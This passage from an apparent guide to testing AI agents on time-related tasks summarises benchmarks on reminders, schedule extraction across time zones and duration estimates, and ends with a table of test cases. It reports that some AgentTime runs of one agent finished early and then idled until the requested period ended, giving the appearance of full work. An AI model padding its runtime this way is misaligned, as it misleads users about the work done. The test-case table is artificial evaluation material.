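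The 65.1% that the paper's abstract attributes to a GPT-5.4 agent is the average of the eight models. GPT-5.4 itself scored 79.1% in that setup. The advantage of optional prompts comes largely from one small model, Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. Without it, the average gain over the model alone falls from 5.1 to about 1.5 percentage points. Each model went through the same week once per setup, so a difference that small could be chance.

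The models completed more of the tasks that depended on the clock than of those that depended on other hidden information (54.7% versus 10.0% with optional prompts). This is a reason for developers to have ordinary software monitor the clock and the inbox, and call the model when something happens.

PM-Bench gives the agent a menu of possible actions, which an assistant in real use does not have. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) therefore also tests its memory method on ProactiveBench, in which an agent follows people as they write or program and must decide whether and how to help.

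### Missed reminders and false alarms

People often mention something once and expect an assistant to remember it. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passenger who puts a cello in the boot of a taxi and later says he has arrived. The assistant should remind him about the cello without being asked.

The benchmark has 488 such scenarios, each in up to three versions. In the basic version, the agent should give a reminder. The second adds an unrelated request to the final message to test whether it distracts the agent. In the third, the user has already dealt with the matter, so the agent should not bring it up. The table gives the percentage of correct replies.

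| Model | Reminder needed | Reminder needed, plus another request | No reminder needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9 | 22.3 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4 | 36.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8 | 64.6 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2 | 91.6 | 43.9 |

GPT-5.2 with high reasoning almost never missed a reminder, but it gave one in 56% of the cases that needed none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that highly proactive models learn to remind people every time. Reasoning does not seem to cause GPT-5.2's false alarms, because they were about as common without it.

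The overall score does not show how often an agent gives needless reminders. Of the 1,265 tasks, 976 call for a reminder, so an agent that gave the relevant reminder on every task would score 77%, well above GPT-4.1's 60%. Users who get needless reminders tend to stop reading them, so testers should report needless and missed reminders separately.

Every version of the 143 deadline scenarios calls for a reminder, so they measure how often an agent misses a needed reminder but not how often it gives an unnecessary one. GPT-4.1 gave the needed reminder in 58.7% of the basic cases, and in 81.1% when the user had explicitly asked for one. With 40,000 tokens of conversation (roughly 30,000 words), the figures fell to 25.9% and 58.0%. Testers who adapt these scenarios can add cases in which the user has already met the deadline or cancelled the plan.

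When asked directly about the earlier remark, GPT-4o answered at least 98% of questions correctly even after 100,000 tokens, but its rate of unprompted reminders fell from over 90% to under 40%. Asking "When is my train?" is therefore a much easier test than checking whether the agent reminds the user in time. The fix for a known deadline is to save it in a scheduler as soon as the user mentions it, so that the reminder doesn't depend on the model's attention hours later.

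### Building a schedule from a conversation

Colleagues usually settle a schedule by talking, so an agent has to extract the constraints from what they say. *TCP* (Ding, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 600 dialogues in which two people plan a project of three tasks. Half the projects fit into a day and half into a week. The speakers mention working hours, breaks, days off and tasks that must wait for others, and the model has to find the best schedule. A program tried every possible schedule to find the reference answers.

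In a simple problem of this type, a project starts at 00:00 GMT. Ben, in Sydney, works from 11:00 to 19:00 local time (GMT+10:00) and needs three hours to write a draft. Ann works from 09:00 to 17:00 GMT and needs two hours to check it. Ben's day begins at 01:00 GMT, so he finishes at 04:00. Ann starts at 09:00 and finishes at 11:00. A model that treats Ben's hours as GMT calculates that he finishes at 14:00 and Ann at 16:00.

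The best model, o4-mini, solved 81.4% of the problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 71.4%, though the paper's text swaps the two figures. GPT-4.1 solved 10.2% when it answered immediately and 57.7% when it worked step by step first. These models date from 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026.

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 85.6% of the week-long problems and 57.1% of the one-day ones, which rely more on time zones. Ding and colleagues also counted errors by time zone and found that New Zealand's were especially high. But they counted each failed problem as an error for every zone it mentioned, even if the model's mistake was overlooking a lunch break. To isolate the effect of time zones, a tester could give the model the same problem twice, once with local times and once with every time converted to UTC.

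### How long the agent's own work takes

To meet a deadline, an agent also has to know how long its work will take. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to estimate the duration of 68 short tasks, from writing a "hello world" program to building a search engine for text patterns. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the real duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times, while the medians for two small open models were only 0.55 and 0.78 times. The abstract's figure of four to seven times too long therefore applies only to the two OpenAI models.

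These tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds, but the models gave answers that would suit a person doing the same work. GPT-5 also judged how long tasks would take by how hard they sounded. In 11 pairs chosen because the harder-sounding task finished sooner, it correctly picked the slower task only twice.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer agents on longer work. The researchers took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks and told each agent to work for the full length of a set period, which ranged from one minute to 60 hours. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex. In separate runs without a time instruction, the researchers compared how long each agent predicted it would take with how long it took.

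| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical error in following the request | 2.9 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| Forecasts that were too long | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Typical error in forecasts | 2.6 times | 3.8 times | 2.9 times |

An error of 2.9 times means the agent took 2.9 times as long as it should have, or about a third as long. Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed. When the requested time was 16 times as long, Fable worked only 1.9 times as long, compared with 12.1 times for Astra. Astra was good at keeping to a given time but no better than Fable at predicting how long a task would take, so testers need to measure the two abilities separately.

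An agent can end on time without having worked for the whole period. In 14 of 158 Astra runs with usable records, the agent appeared to finish early and then told the computer to wait until the period was over. Waiting may even be the best response to a badly worded instruction, since requests for the longest periods improved the score on only about a quarter of the tasks. "Work on this for an hour" can mean a limit, a target or a minimum, so test writers have to specify which they mean.

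AgentTime does not test the more common instruction to finish by a certain time. A tester can check this with a simulated clock and a tool that always takes 40 minutes. If a report is due at 17:00 and the agent gets the request at 16:10, it can finish with ten minutes to spare. If it gets the request at 16:30, it can't finish until 17:10, and it should say so immediately rather than after missing the deadline. If the agent fails, the tester can repeat the run with the tool's duration in the prompt to see whether a bad estimate was the cause.

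### A set of test cases

The cases below combine the faults described so far. Times are for New York in 2027 unless otherwise noted in the table. The expected state is what the scorer should find when the agent replies or, in cases that need no question, after the due time. Asking a question where the last column is "None" lowers the agent's score, but by less than a wrong booking does.

| Request and situation | Expected final state | Confirming question |
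|---|---|---|
| "Meet every Thursday at 9", from a New York organizer with a guest in London | One weekly event at 09:00 in America/New_York, which the guest sees at 13:00 on 18 and 25 March | None |
| "Run the backup at 02:30 every night", on 1 March | A nightly job, with no run yet set for 14 March | "There is no 02:30 on 14 March. Should the backup run at 03:00 or skip that night?" |
| "Send the rent at 01:30 on 7 November" | One payment | None, because either 01:30 will do |
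| The payment tool transfers the money, then reports a timeout | One payment, which the agent has confirmed | None |
| "Pay the cleaner on the 31st of every month" | No payments scheduled yet | "In shorter months, should I pay on the last day?" |
| "Remind me of Leo's birthday every year", born 29 February 2024 | No reminder yet for years without a 29 February | "In other years, would you like it on 28 February or 1 March?" |
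| "Wake me tomorrow at 9", at 00:20 on Friday 12 March | An alarm at 09:00 on Friday | "I've set it for this morning, Friday. Did you mean Saturday?" |
| "Call the office tomorrow at 9", from a New Yorker in Tokyo at 10:00 on Tuesday 12 January | No reminder yet | "Is that 09:00 on Wednesday in Tokyo or in New York?" |
| A weekly transfer, after the user has withdrawn permission | No transfer, and a message to the user | None |
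| A reminder to renew a passport, after the user has said it is done | No reminder | None |
| "Send the report by 17:00", at 16:30, when the work takes 40 minutes | Work under way, and a warning to the user | "It will be ready at about 17:10. Is that all right, or should I send a shorter version by 17:00?" |
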